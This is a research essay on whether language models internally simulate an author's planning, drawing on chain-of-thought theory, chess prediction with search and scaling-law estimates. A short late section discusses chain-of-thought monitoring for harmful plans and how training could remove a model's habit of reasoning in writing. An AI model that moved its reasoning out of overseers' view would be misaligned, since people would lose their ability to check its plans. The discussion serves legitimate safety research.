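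In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, Yudkowsky (2023) argued from such cases that predicting text can be harder than writing it. His simplest example is a list in which each line gives the product of two prime numbers and then the primes. To write the line "8633, 89, 97", the person who made the list only had to multiply, while a model has to factor 8633 before it can predict 89. Yudkowsky expected models to fail at this for large primes, but argued that the training loss keeps rewarding improvement beyond human ability.

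Commenters mostly accepted that point but disputed what follows from it. One objected that knowing the lowest possible loss reveals little about the loss a particular system can reach, which depends on its limits and design. A reply on the Alignment Forum suggested that the simplest way to predict a person's systematic errors is often to emulate the process behind them. For example, a pupil who always subtracts the smaller digit from the larger in each column will write 52 − 38 = 26. A model can predict the 26 by running the pupil's faulty method, which takes fewer steps than the correct one.

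So a hidden process isn't necessarily long, and the model may also be able to predict its result without reproducing it. *Implications of predicting the next token* (2026) claims that perfect prediction would require inferring the author's state of mind in enough detail to get the exact word, but that models presumably often rely on proxies, such as understanding the scene and what happens next in it. A commenter on that piece suggested another possibility: a model that already had a planning module might reuse it to predict agents similar to itself, which could take fewer resources than building a separate model of their planning.

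### A hundred steps per word

People who speak without preparation may have no more serial steps between words than a transformer does. The argument goes back to Jerome Feldman and Dana Ballard, who pointed out in 1982 how slow neurons are. A neuron takes a few milliseconds to respond, yet people recognize a face or understand a word within a few hundred milliseconds, so the brain must do this in about a hundred sequential steps. *Computing with structured connectionist networks* treats this "hundred-step-rule" as a major constraint on any computational model of behaviour, and contrasts it with the millions of steps that AI programs of the time needed for similar tasks.

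At 150 words a minute, a speaker takes 0.4 seconds per word, enough time for about a hundred neural steps. Frontier models probably have about that many layers. Yudkowsky makes a similar comparison when he writes that GPT-4 has to predict carefully crafted text as if improvising it, in 200 serial steps or however many layers it has.

The match is rough because the units differ. One layer of a transformer can look something up anywhere in the text, which no single neuron can do. The brain also carries its full internal state from one word to the next, so over a 25-word sentence a speaker can run one unbroken chain of about 2,500 steps and use it to prepare the end of the sentence while saying the beginning. A transformer can lengthen its chain only through the tokens it writes.

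The comparison fails when a person thinks silently before writing. At the same rate, a chess player who thinks for 20 minutes has time for about 300,000 steps before writing one move. An essayist who spends ten hours on 2,000 words averages about 4,500 steps per word. Revision makes that average misleading, because an opening sentence rewritten last may depend on all nine million steps.

These figures are upper limits on the length of the chain of thought. Much of the time is spent on typing, rereading and ideas that leave no trace in the result, and a parallel method might shorten the rest. Still, the claim that speakers take few steps between words supports single-pass simulation only for conversation and other improvised text.

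### Facts that never appear together

Written steps also help for a reason that has little to do with depth. In *Why think step by step?*, Prystawski, Li and Goodman (2023) proposed that reasoning is useful because experience is local, meaning that people and documents mostly deal with a few closely related things at a time. An encyclopedia's page on France names the capital, and its page on Paris describes the climate, but perhaps neither mentions "the climate of France's capital". A model asked about this can answer more reliably if it first writes "Paris".

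For three variables A, B and C, where A affects C only through B, the calculation is

P(C | A) = Σ P(C | B) · P(B | A), summed over the values of B

Suppose the bridge on the way to the station opens for ships on 80% of high tides, and a walker misses the train 90% of the time when the bridge is open for ships and 10% of the time when it is closed to them. At high tide, the chance of missing the train is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. Someone who has read one report about tides and the bridge and another about the bridge and missed trains can calculate this without having seen tides and trains mentioned together.

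Prystawski and colleagues tested the idea in ten artificial worlds, each with 100 yes-or-no variables that influenced one another through a random network. For each world they trained a ten-layer transformer from scratch on a million short lists of variables and their values. In the local condition, each list covered one neighbourhood of the network. They also kept 25 strongly related pairs of variables from appearing in the same list.

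They then gave the model the value of one variable from such a pair and asked for the probability of the other. When the model answered directly, it tended to ignore that value and give the other variable's overall frequency. When it could first generate other variables and their values, its estimates were much closer to the truth. Most of this advantage disappeared in two control conditions, one where the lists covered nearly the whole network and one where their neighbourhoods didn't match the real influences. Direct answers were also nearly perfect for related pairs that had appeared together in the local lists, so the model didn't need any steps for those pairs.

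Combining local training with intermediate steps was also efficient. A model that answered directly needed more than three times as much training to do equally well, even though it saw nearly all the variables at once, including the test pairs.

The training text contained no worked reasoning, only lists of values in random order, yet the models produced useful intermediate steps. About 70% of the time, the variables they generated captured all the influence of the clue on the target. A model could do this by following each variable with one that usually appears near it. The results therefore show how step-by-step reasoning can arise from local associations, without planning where the steps lead.

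### Putting the missing thoughts back

If unwritten thoughts matter for prediction, adding them to the training text should make the text easier to learn from. *Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts* (Ruan, Band and colleagues, 2025) tested this by treating web text as the compressed result of a longer thought process. Earlier, *Quiet-STaR* (2024) trained a model to generate its own rationales while reading ordinary web text.

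Ruan and colleagues split mathematical web pages into passages of about eight sentences. They gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, each passage and the text before it, and asked for the background knowledge and reasoning that led from the earlier text to the passage. They then continued training TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, on the passages together with these inferred thoughts. Markers distinguished the thoughts from the original text.

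They compared this with other ways to spend the same training budget of 8 billion tokens. All but one of the methods started from the same 480 million tokens of web text:

| Training text | Score on MATH | Score on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| The original text, repeated | 5.7% | 5.8% |
| 8 billion tokens of new text, without repetition | 11.2% | 13.3% |
| The original text, rephrased with reasoning steps | 19.4% | 21.1% |
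| The original text with inferred thoughts | 25.4% | 33.6% |

GPT-4o-mini is a much stronger model than TinyLlama, so its thoughts also add knowledge that the web pages lacked. The rephrased text also came from GPT-4o-mini but led to lower scores, which suggests that the extra knowledge doesn't explain the whole gain.

In a further experiment, TinyLlama learned from a small set of GPT-4o-mini's thoughts and then produced its own. For each passage *x*, it generated four candidate thoughts and picked one at random, with chances proportional to

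weight = p(*z*, *x*) / q(*z* | *x*)

where p is the model's probability for the thought and the passage together, and q is its probability of proposing that thought after seeing the passage. The rule favours thoughts that are plausible in themselves and make the passage likely. Ruan and colleagues trained a new model on the chosen thoughts and repeated the process. Scores on MATH rose for three rounds.

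The experiments suggest that a small model doesn't recover much of the missing reasoning from finished text alone. This may not hold for larger models or other kinds of text, because Ruan and colleagues tested only one model size and mostly mathematical text. The tests also allowed written reasoning, so the scores measure how well the models reason in writing, not how much they can compute in a single forward pass.

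Inferring a thought from its result is also easier than having the thought. GPT-4o-mini was given the passage it had to explain, just as an annotator already knows the winning move. The tidy justification it generated may have little in common with the author's actual thinking. Ruan and colleagues call their passage-by-passage method "myopic" and doubt that it can capture the layers of planning behind a novel or a research paper.

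### Does choosing the next step take a reasoner?

On one view, a model can predict written reasoning without containing a reasoner. It was trained on millions of worked steps, each close to the one before, and it produces the next step in the same way. The written text contains the earlier results, so the network never has to represent the whole argument internally.

Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) found evidence for this view in *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*. They trained probes to predict a model's final answer from its activations at each point in its written reasoning, across 12 kinds of task. One task was to decide whether a digit appears an odd or even number of times in a list. They had trained a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters to do this by counting through the list in writing. With one digit left to count, the probe's average probability for the right answer was 0.51, no better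 than guessing. Right after the model counted the last digit, the average was 0.97.

The probes' early predictions were better on questions of knowledge and common sense, but were still less accurate than the model's own immediate answers. Xu and colleagues interpret the early signals as a rough impression of the answer, and conclude that the models mostly move from step to step without a precise overall plan.

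However, the counting task is weak evidence for that conclusion. A person adding up a column of figures has a complete plan from the start but doesn't know the total until the end. An early answer would show that the model had skipped ahead in the calculation, but a model can plan which steps to take without doing that. Counting also leaves hardly any choice of steps.

The opposing view starts from that choice. An example is this problem: "Alice has three more apples than Bob. Dan has as many as Alice and Carol together. Bob has twice as many as Carol. Carol has five. How many does Alice have?" A good solution starts with Carol and never mentions Dan. To write "Carol" first, the model has to trace the question back from Alice to Bob to Carol before it writes any steps.

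Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, studied larger problems of this kind, with up to 28 stated quantities in shuffled order. They trained small GPT-2 models from scratch on problems with written solutions that contained only the necessary steps. The models solved 99% of new problems, including many whose solution patterns were absent from training, and almost never computed a quantity they didn't need. Probes could identify the necessary quantities before the model wrote its first step. The activations at that point also predicted some mistakes.

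Depth mattered even though the models wrote out every calculation. A 16-layer model solved longer problems than a four-layer model with twice as many parameters. Ye and colleagues attribute this to the unwritten work of choosing what to compute. That work involves tracing back from the question through a chain of lookups, like finding the first node on a star graph, so even a fully worked solution can leave out part of the reasoning.

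That mental work is look-ahead but needn't be search. Each problem has one set of necessary quantities, and a model can find it by following the links backwards, without comparing plans.

### Forks in the written reasoning

Both views predict the same behaviour wherever one step determines the next. They differ where several next steps are valid but only some help to answer the question. A decisive experiment would use problems in which the most natural next step leads to a dead end, and vary how many steps later this becomes apparent. A pure step-by-step predictor would take the natural step every time, while a model with look-ahead would avoid it as long as the dead end was close enough.

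Existing results are mixed. Bachmann and Nagarajan's models wrote valid paths through star graphs but chose the first branch at random, so they imitated the written solutions without learning the reasoning needed to choose that branch. Ye and colleagues' models made the right choice. One likely reason is that their training set deliberately included more easy problems than hard ones, whereas each of Bachmann and Nagarajan's experiments used star graphs of a single size.

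A model might also pass the test with a broad heuristic about which steps suit which questions. To rule this out, researchers could find the activations that mark a quantity as necessary, switch them off without changing the text, and check whether the model then leaves out the step for that quantity. Nainani and colleagues did something similar with a model writing code to form the largest possible number from a list of digits. As the model was about to write the variable name "digits", a feature for the later word "sort" was already active. When they suppressed the feature, the model dropped the sorting approach and began with "max_num = 0".

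In that program, the choice of the next step depended on a step the model hadn't yet written. Predicting each step only from the last one can't explain that. But the model may simply have learned that programs for this kind of task usually sort the digits.

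## How much prediction loss a simulated planner would save

Training favours a planner only if it predicts some words better than heuristics do, and by enough to justify the network capacity it uses.

The gain on a single word is easy to calculate. If simulating the author's planning raises the probability of the word that occurs from *p* to *q*, the log loss falls by

(−ln *p*) − (−ln *q*) = ln(*q* / *p*)

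measured in nats, the unit of loss with natural logarithms. Going from 0.3 to 0.6 saves ln 2, or 0.69 nats. Going from 0.9 to certainty saves only 0.11, so a planner gains little on words that a heuristic already predicts well.

### The saving as a difference between two losses

Let *V* be the set of predictors that fit into one forward pass and use only heuristics. Let *U* contain these predictors and ones that also simulate the author's planning. The saving is the loss of the best predictor in *V* minus the loss of the best predictor in *U*.

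Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, worked out the theory of such comparisons. For any set *V* of allowed predictors, they define

H_V(*Y* | *X*) = the lowest average of −log *f*(*y* | *x*) that any predictor *f* in *V* can reach

where *x* is the information available (here, the text so far) and *y* is the outcome to predict (the next word). The saving is then H_V − H_U. It can't be negative, because adding predictors to a set never makes the best one worse.

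The reduction in prediction loss depends on how long the simulations in *U* may run. If they have to fit into one forward pass, the reduction is what training can reward in an ordinary transformer. Allowing them to run for hours makes the reduction larger, but a single pass can't achieve the additional reduction.

The definition also separates a lack of computation from a lack of data. The predictive *V*-information that *x* carries about *y* is

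I_V(*X* → *Y*) = H_V(*Y*) − H_V(*Y* | *X*)

or how much the best predictor in *V* improves when it can see *x*. Xu and colleagues give the example of intercepted messages in cipher. In Shannon's classical theory of information, which ignores the cost of computing, the messages reveal the enemy's plans completely, since anyone with unlimited computing power could decipher them. For a reader who can't break the cipher, they carry almost no usable information. Deciphering adds nothing in Shannon's sense, but it greatly increases what the reader can use.

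A story that lays out the map to the station is a mild cipher of this kind. It gives every road and its travel time, so a reader who knows that the woman wants the quickest route has all the facts needed to predict "church". A predictor that can't add up the times for each route can't use those facts. More training text wouldn't help, because H_V already assumes the best predictor in the set.

*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) adds the length of the predictor to the account. For a given limit *T* on running time, it looks for the program that gives the shortest total description of the data:

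total = length of the program + information the program fails to predict

A planner is a fairly short program but takes a long time to run. A large set of heuristics runs quickly, though writing them all down makes the program long. When time is tightly limited, the best description of a set of chess games may therefore be mostly heuristics, even if a search would describe them more briefly given more time.

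### What no simulation can predict

If *V* includes every possible predictor, H_V equals the Shannon entropy, the loss that remains with unlimited computation. Part of this loss comes from chance. If two routes to the station both take 7 minutes and the woman picks one at random, even a perfect simulation of her planning has a loss of ln 2 on the word that names her choice.

Private thoughts have the same effect. She may go by the market because she owes the fishmonger money, a debt the story never mentions. A predictor can estimate how often people have such reasons, but it can't deduce this particular reason from the map.

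Simulating a planner who is too good makes predictions worse. Suppose that 80% of walkers take the quicker of two roads and the rest misjudge it:

| Predictor | Probability for the quicker road | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Knows how often people get it right | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Guesses | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Simulates a perfect planner | 0.99 | 0.93 |

The perfect planner picks the better road every time but has a higher loss than guessing, because log loss penalizes its confident predictions whenever a walker makes a mistake. A simulation reduces prediction loss only if it includes the author's limits as well as their goals.

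### A worked estimate

How often would a planner help? Assume, for illustration, that 20 tokens in every 1,000 depend on a plan, and that simulation raises their probability from 0.3 to 0.6. The average saving per token is

20 × ln 2 / 1,000 = 0.014 nats

To judge whether that is a lot, we can compare it with the benefit of a larger model. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind fitted a widely used scaling law in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022):

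loss = 1.69 + 406.4 / *N*^0.34 + 410.7 / *D*^0.28

where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. For a model with 70 billion parameters, the middle term is 0.083. Doubling the parameters multiplies it by 0.79, which saves 0.018 nats. The assumed planner would therefore be worth about four fifths of a doubling.

That result depends heavily on the assumptions:

| Planned tokens per 1,000 | Probability without simulation | Probability with simulation | Saving in nats per token | Compared with doubling a 70-billion model |
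|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.014 | 79% |
| 20 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.004 | 21% |
| 20 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.036 | 204% |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.001 | 8% |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.6 | 0.008 | 47% |
| 100 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.069 | 395% |

In the second row, a better heuristic gives the planned words a probability of 0.5 instead of 0.3, which removes nearly three quarters of the saving. In the fifth row, planned words are a tenth as common as in the first, but heuristics fail on them almost completely, so the saving is still about half a doubling.

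The comparison is accurate only to within an order of magnitude. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted their law to models of up to about 16 billion parameters, and the loss per token varies with the text and the tokenizer.

### Human chess moves with and without search

In chess and Go, researchers can measure the saving almost directly. They can train a network to predict the moves that people make, add a search, and see whether the predictions improve. The search runs outside the network, so the depth of a forward pass doesn't limit it.

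The first results were discouraging. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) introduced Maia, a family of networks that predict the moves of players at a given rating, and reported that tree search tended to make the predictions worse. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, got better results from the same networks by keeping the search close to the moves that Maia considered likely. They simulated 50 lines of play per position and measured how often the top prediction matched the move played:

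| Players | Network alone | Network with search |
|---|---|---|
| Chess, rated 1100 | 51.1% | 51.3% |
| Chess, rated 1500 | 52.4% | 52.9% |
| Chess, rated 1900 | 53.2% | 54.3% |
| Go professionals | 57.8% | 58.5% |

In chess, search improves predictions more for stronger players, as we would expect if stronger players plan more. When Jacob and colleagues gave the search's own evaluations much more weight, accuracy for players rated 1100 fell to 47.4%, an example of the overly perfect planner. With some adjustment of the output, search also lowered the log loss in both games. *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (2024) reports a similarly small gain for a later network, Allie, whose accuracy rose from 55.7% to 55.9% with search.

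The gains are much larger among the best players. *Matilda* (Carlson, 2026) took the 16 likeliest moves according to Maia-3, the latest Maia network, and had Stockfish search each of them. A small network then adjusted Maia-3's probabilities using Stockfish's evaluations. Log loss fell by 21.9% for players rated above 3000 on Lichess, by 11.9% for those between 2900 and 3000, and by less than 1% for those between 2500 and 2800.

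The low figure for the last group is not very informative, because below 2800 Carlson had search results only for the slower games, about 6% of the total. The high figure is better supported. The reduction was still 18.5% in fast games alone, the kind Maia-3 had trained on. Carlson attributes this reduction to the search after comparing versions trained on identical data with and without Stockfish's evaluations. However, the high figure comes from only 105 players. Carlson removed all accounts that Lichess had marked as bots or rule-breakers, which made up most of the accounts at this level, but any undetected players who consult an engine would inflate the result.

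These reductions are smaller than the 58% in the worked estimate, where raising a word's probability from 0.3 to 0.6 cuts the loss on it from 1.20 to 0.51 nats. If planning instead cut the loss on each planned word by 21.9%, the reduction Carlson found for elite players, 20 planned words in 1,000 would save 0.005 nats per token, or 30% of a doubling.

Many moves need no planning, so an average over all moves understates how much search helps on those that do. Carlson reports a 41% reduction in prediction loss on positions where the move Maia-3 rates most likely fails to a tactic and the player avoided it. But this group excludes cases where the player fell for the tactic, where search would have made the prediction worse.

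Even with search and a profile of each player's style, the top prediction for players above 3000 was right only 68.4% of the time. Some of the errors must come from chance and the players' private thoughts.

### Which words gain from written thinking

The closest experiments on ordinary text let a model write out a thought before it predicts the next token. In an early one, *Quiet-STaR*, a 7-billion-parameter model generated a short thought after every token of web text. The thoughts hardly improved prediction on average, but they helped disproportionately with difficult tokens, such as the name of the theorem that applies or the start of the next step in a proof. *Quiet-STaR* conjectures that extra thought makes little or no difference for most passages of online text.

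The type of training text also mattered. The model's score on GSM8K rose from 5.9% to 10.9% after training on mathematical web pages, but only to 8.1% after training on general web pages. This fits the idea that general text has fewer words worth thinking about, but the gap could also arise because the mathematical pages resemble the test more closely.

Dong, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Pre-Training*, measured the effect on hard tokens separately. They trained a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model on solutions to competition mathematics problems. The model wrote a chain of thought before naming the next token, and received a reward if the token was right. They grouped the test positions by entropy, here the uncertainty of the model's own direct prediction:

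| Entropy of the position | Correct when predicting directly | Correct after trained thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0.5 | 41.6% | 45.1% |
| Above 1.0 | 29.5% | 33.6% |
| Above 1.5 | 20.4% | 23.8% |

On average, thinking brought the model level with a 32-billion-parameter model that predicted directly, so it helped about as much as doubling the model's size. But the test covered only competition mathematics and left out the easiest tokens. Accuracy also can't be converted into log loss, since the correct token's probability can rise from 0.3 to 0.4 without making it the top choice. Even after thinking, the model got three quarters of the hardest tokens wrong. Many of those probably depended on how the author phrased the solution.

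Reasoning first helped only after training. Before training, the same model got 3.3% of the first group right when it reasoned first. Being able to reason about a problem doesn't automatically make a model able to reason about what an author will write next.

Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025), in *RLP*, used the saving itself as the reward. For each thought, the model earns

reward = log P(next token | text, thought) − log P(next token | text)

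where a slightly older average of the same model supplies the second term. They prove that the average reward equals the reduction in log loss. A thought that raises the right token from 0.3 to 0.6 earns 0.69, exactly as in the worked estimate.

However, their main results are benchmark scores. Training a 1.7-billion-parameter model on ordinary web pages raised its average score from 34.2% to 42.1%, nearly as high as the 43.4% from the best set of reasoning problems. Thinking therefore seems to help predict enough of the words on web pages to make them useful for training. It is still unclear how common those words are, because the model may mainly have learned to write better solutions, which directly raises benchmark scores.

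An example in Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Thinking Augmented Pre-training*, shows what such a word can look like. The token is "890", the answer to a problem about polynomials and divisors. One well-known competition problem with this answer asks for the largest *n* such that *n* + 10 divides *n*³ + 100. Since

*n*³ + 100 = (*n* + 10)(*n*² − 10*n* + 100) − 900

Since *n* + 10 must divide 900, *n* is at most 890. The solution takes only a few steps, but the first is hard to find. A model that learns to predict the token directly may just memorize it.

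Wang and colleagues had a model write an expert's thoughts about each training document and added them to the text. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens of this material scored 50.1% on GSM8K, compared with 19.2% for one trained on the same amount of ordinary text. The thoughts were longest for mathematics and physics, and about 50% longer for documents that needed advanced reasoning than for those that needed none. These lengths suggest which documents leave out the most reasoning, but they don't measure the saving in prediction loss, because each thought came after its document and so couldn't help to predict it.

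Later work rewards thinking that helps a model predict a whole passage. This suits plans better because a plan usually affects more than the next word. *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (2025) has the model reason before it predicts the next segment of a text. *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (2026) first trains a model on examples of thinking, then rewards thoughts that help it continue a document.

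### Why written thoughts are a rough guide

Written thinking can reduce prediction loss more than an internal planner could. Hatamizadeh and colleagues allowed thoughts of up to 2,048 tokens, which gave the model up to 2,048 extra forward passes. Written thoughts also help with things other than planning, such as remembering a theorem's name.

In other ways, these experiments may understate the saving. The thoughts come from small models with little training in this unusual task, and thoughts from a better model might save more. The direct predictions may also already use some internal look-ahead, in which case the comparison measures only the further saving from written thoughts.

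Experiments with unwritten steps avoid some of these problems. *Trading Depth for Time in Recurrent Transformers* (2026) describes a 16-layer model that can run one or two extra passes before each token without writing anything. The loss, here in bits per byte of text, was

| Extra passes | Loss | Further saving, converted to nats per token |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.789 | |
| 1 | 0.778 | 0.030 |
| 2 | 0.776 | 0.006 |

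The conversion assumes four bytes per token. The first extra pass saves twice as much as the imagined planner, but the second saves far less. The figures cover every use of extra steps, including recall and grammar, so planning can account for only part of the savings. A 100-layer model would probably gain less than a 16-layer one, because it already has room for many of the same steps.

*Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier* (2026) tests a design that feeds each token's final internal state into the next token's input. In models of up to 778 million parameters, this design outperformed an ordinary transformer with the same computation and data, provided there was enough distinct text per parameter. Removing the limit on serial depth thus lowers the loss on text, but the total loss again doesn't show how much of the gain comes from planning.

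Other methods could bring the measurement closer to internal simulation:

- *Fast Quiet-STaR* (2025) shortens a model's written thoughts in stages, until it predicts the next token without any.
- *Thinking into the Future* (2026) trains unwritten steps to predict words further ahead.
- *LoopRPT* (2026) applies the reward for correct next tokens to the loops of a looped transformer.
- *Think-at-Hard* (2025) runs a second loop only at some tokens and records which kinds of token trigger it.

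### What the planner costs

A planner inside the network uses attention heads, feedforward units and space in the residual streams that could otherwise store facts or heuristics. Other circuits can work alongside it in the same layers.

The scaling law gives a rough idea of the price. If the planner takes a share *s* of the parameters away from everything else, the loss on other predictions rises as if the model had shrunk from *N* to (1 − *s*)*N* parameters. Setting this rise equal to the assumed saving of 0.014 nats gives the largest share the planner can take before it costs more than it saves:

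| Parameters | Saving from doubling them | Largest share for the planner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.074 | 11% |
| 8 billion | 0.037 | 20% |
| 70 billion | 0.018 | 36% |
| 1 trillion | 0.007 | 64% |

The calculation treats all parameters as interchangeable, and the last two rows are for models much larger than those Hoffmann and colleagues used for their fit. Still, it suggests that a large model could easily spare the parameters for a planner that saved this much loss. If the planner needed 100 million parameters, it would take up 10% of the smallest model in the table and 0.01% of the largest.

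The effect of depth on prediction loss is harder to estimate. *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?* (2026) compares looped transformers with ordinary ones of the same depth. In its fitted law, running one block *r* times is equivalent to having *r*^0.46 separate blocks, so four runs are equivalent to about 1.9 blocks. A looped model with 410 million parameters and four loops matched an ordinary one with 580 million, but took as much compute to train as an ordinary one with a billion.

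A search needs to reuse one operation, so if search accounted for most of the benefit of depth, repeated blocks should do nearly as well as separate ones. On ordinary text they don't, which suggests that most of the benefit comes from having more distinct weights. But poor training could also explain some of the shortfall, since the exponent dropped to 0.38 when the loops were trained with a common shortcut.

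The simulated planner would also save less loss where heuristics already raise the probability of the planned words. The reduction could be large, judging by the strong play of the searchless chess networks listed in *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026).

Finally, the saving may come only once the whole search works, as on the star graphs. In the worked estimate, a half-built planner that raised the probability from 0.30 to 0.31 would save only 0.0007 nats per token, so training would do little to preserve its parts.

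### Whether larger models change the balance

The best argument for an eventual planner is that other improvements save less as models grow. Under the scaling law, doubling a model saves 0.074 nats at a billion parameters but only 0.007 at a trillion. If heuristics stay at 0.3 on planned words, a planner saves 0.014 nats at either size. That is about a fifth of the saving from doubling the smaller model, and twice the saving from doubling the larger one. Rare words can then matter a great deal, because few other improvements of that size are left.

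Carlson's results give this some support. The study's 23-million-parameter version of Maia-3 achieves over 99% of the accuracy of a 73-million-parameter version, so more than tripling the network's size hardly improved its predictions. Adding search raised the smaller version's accuracy on fast games between players rated above 3000 from 60.1% to 66.1%. Simulation therefore helped where the heuristic had nearly stopped improving with size and the players could calculate well.

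The first argument for heuristics is that a network learns them before it learns a planner. A heuristic that works a tenth of the time lowers the loss immediately, and training can then refine it. By the time a network is large enough to have spare capacity for a planner, it has had a long time to learn heuristics for the same words. If these raise the probability of those words from 0.3 to 0.5, the planner's saving falls to 0.004 nats, about half of what doubling the parameters would save even at a trillion parameters. The planner also has to model each author's errors, which a network can learn heuristics for directly from examples.

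Most writers are also more like the 1900 players than the best in the world. Fifty simulated lines of play improved the predictions for that group by about one percentage point, in a game where every move is a decision with consequences, unlike most words on an ordinary web page.

Both arguments depend on how well heuristics predict planned words as models grow. Researchers could measure this by marking the words that depend on a plan in a large sample of text, then comparing the loss on those words across models of different sizes. If it falls as fast as the loss on other words, heuristics are still improving at predicting them. If it levels off but still drops when models write out their thoughts first, a simulated planner could reduce loss that heuristics would leave even in larger models.

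## What writing out the reasoning adds

A model that can write before it answers can spread a planner's search over several forward passes. It can do part of the work, write down the result, and continue from there in the next pass.

### Back to the first layer

Each written token enters the next pass at the first layer, so every token adds another trip through the whole stack. With *L* layers and *T* tokens written before the answer, the longest chain of layers grows from *L* to as many as

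*L* × (*T* + 1)

For a 62-layer model that writes 1,000 tokens, that is about 62,000 layers in sequence.

Tracking five cups through a series of swaps shows how little work each pass then needs to do. Suppose the model writes down the order of the cups after every swap:

| Swap | Order afterwards |
|---|---|
| (start) | A B C D E |
| Positions 1 and 2 | B A C D E |
| Positions 2 and 5 | B E C D A |
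| Positions 1 and 3 | C E B D A |
| Positions 4 and 5 | C E B A D |

Each row depends only on the previous row and one swap, even if there are a thousand swaps. The text can hold everything the model needs, because five cups have only 120 possible orders, or about 7 bits. A model that answers immediately has to combine all the swaps in one pass.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, trained small transformers on a similar task with arbitrary shuffles of five objects. Without written steps, the models usually got about 20% of answers right, no better than guessing. In another version, the models were trained with the running order as extra labels but couldn't read those labels as input. Written steps worked much better than these labels, especially in models with few layers, so their benefit isn't only that they give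 the models extra information to learn from during training.

### How much each step buys

Li and colleagues proved that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can carry out any circuit of *T* gates by writing *T* tokens, each the output of one gate. The positional encoding records which gate comes next and where its inputs are. Attention fetches the two inputs, and the feedforward network combines them. The circuit can have any depth because each gate's output re-enters at the first layer.

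Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how a transformer's power depends on the number of written steps for a prompt of *n* tokens:

| Written steps | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC0 |
| About log *n* | Only problems in L (logarithmic memory) |
| About *n* | Every task of tracking a fixed set of states, including the five cups |
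| About *n*² | Whether a route exists on a map of one-way streets |
| Any polynomial in *n* | Exactly the problems in P |

Li and colleagues explain why a few steps add so little. For a prompt of 1,024 tokens, log *n* is 10. If each written token is a 0 or a 1, ten tokens can form only 1,024 texts. A shallow circuit can try them all in parallel and keep the one the model would have written. With 1,024 written tokens, there are 2^1024 possible texts, far too many to try.

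Writing out polynomially many steps lets a transformer solve some hard planning problems, such as finding the best policy when actions have chance outcomes, which is complete for P. That many steps are still not enough to decide whether a STRIPS plan exists unless P equals PSPACE, and they are provably not enough to solve chess on an *n*-by-*n* board.

In *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) proved that a similar contrast holds for nested arithmetic such as 7 × (6 − (2 + 1)). They used remainders after division by a prime to keep the numbers small. If TC0 and NC1 differ, no transformer with a fixed number of layers and polynomial width can give the answer directly for expressions of every length. But a five-layer transformer of constant width can write out the solution one operation at a time.

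These theorems show that suitable weights exist, and some assume slight changes to the standard design. A polynomial number of passes can also be enormous, and Merrill and Sabharwal consider it likely to be intractable in practice for a large model.

### Tasks that resist shortening

*Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (Amiri, Huang and colleagues, 2025) proves limits on how few reasoning steps a model can write and still get the answer. It studies a simplified transformer in which each attention head reads exactly one position. To decide whether a string of *N* bits contains an even or odd number of 1s (its parity), this transformer must write a number of steps proportional to *N*. Multiplying two *N*-digit numbers takes at least about *N* steps. A fast method needs about *N* log *N*, compared with *N*² for the method taught in school.

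These bounds don't rely on any unproved conjecture, but they cover only worst cases and depend on the simplified attention. In the simplified model, a transformer can't compute parity even with polynomially many blank tokens. Ordinary attention can average over many positions, and parity is in TC0, so a transformer with ordinary attention and enough blank tokens can compute parity in principle.

Trained transformers still have trouble with parity on long inputs unless they write out the running result. In experiments with up to 500 bits, Amiri and colleagues found that models could skip at most about two of every three written steps.

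Written steps also make parity easier to learn. Kim and Suzuki (2024), in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, analysed a one-layer transformer learning to find the parity of *k* bits within a longer string. It could learn the task in one weight update when trained on the correct intermediate results, whereas any of the usual training methods needs a great many updates without them. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) derives a similar advantage for the parity of a whole string.

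### Necessity and propensity

Alignment researchers care about written reasoning because people or other models can check it for signs of a harmful plan. The main reason for relying on it, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues quote from Korbak and colleagues, is that "thinking out loud is necessary for hard tasks".

A model may write out its reasoning because it can't do the task in one forward pass (necessity), or out of habit, even when it could have answered immediately (propensity). Further training could remove the habit, for example by rewarding short answers, but removing a true necessity would require changing the number of layers or loops.

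The claim also depends on what "hard" means. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use the word for tasks that benefit from a lot of serial computation. The argument from architecture is strong for those tasks but much weaker for tasks that people find hard. For example, GPT-6 Astra correctly answers 77% of a set of competition mathematics problems, which most people would call hard, without writing any reasoning.

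Many tasks fall between necessity and propensity, because the model needs to write out its reasoning even though its architecture doesn't require it. For example, language models could solve 20-step star graphs when they wrote out the steps but failed on much shorter ones when they didn't. They had enough layers, but training hadn't found suitable weights. Better training could remove this need without changing the architecture.

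### What happens when the text is erased

A direct test is to let a model finish its reasoning, replace the text with filler, and then ask for an answer. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) proves a limit on how accurate any transformer can be under these conditions. Once the model's own text is gone, only a fixed number of passes contribute to the answer, and together they amount to a shallow circuit. The model's accuracy therefore can't exceed the task's ceiling, which is He and colleagues' term for the best accuracy a shallow circuit can reach on the task.

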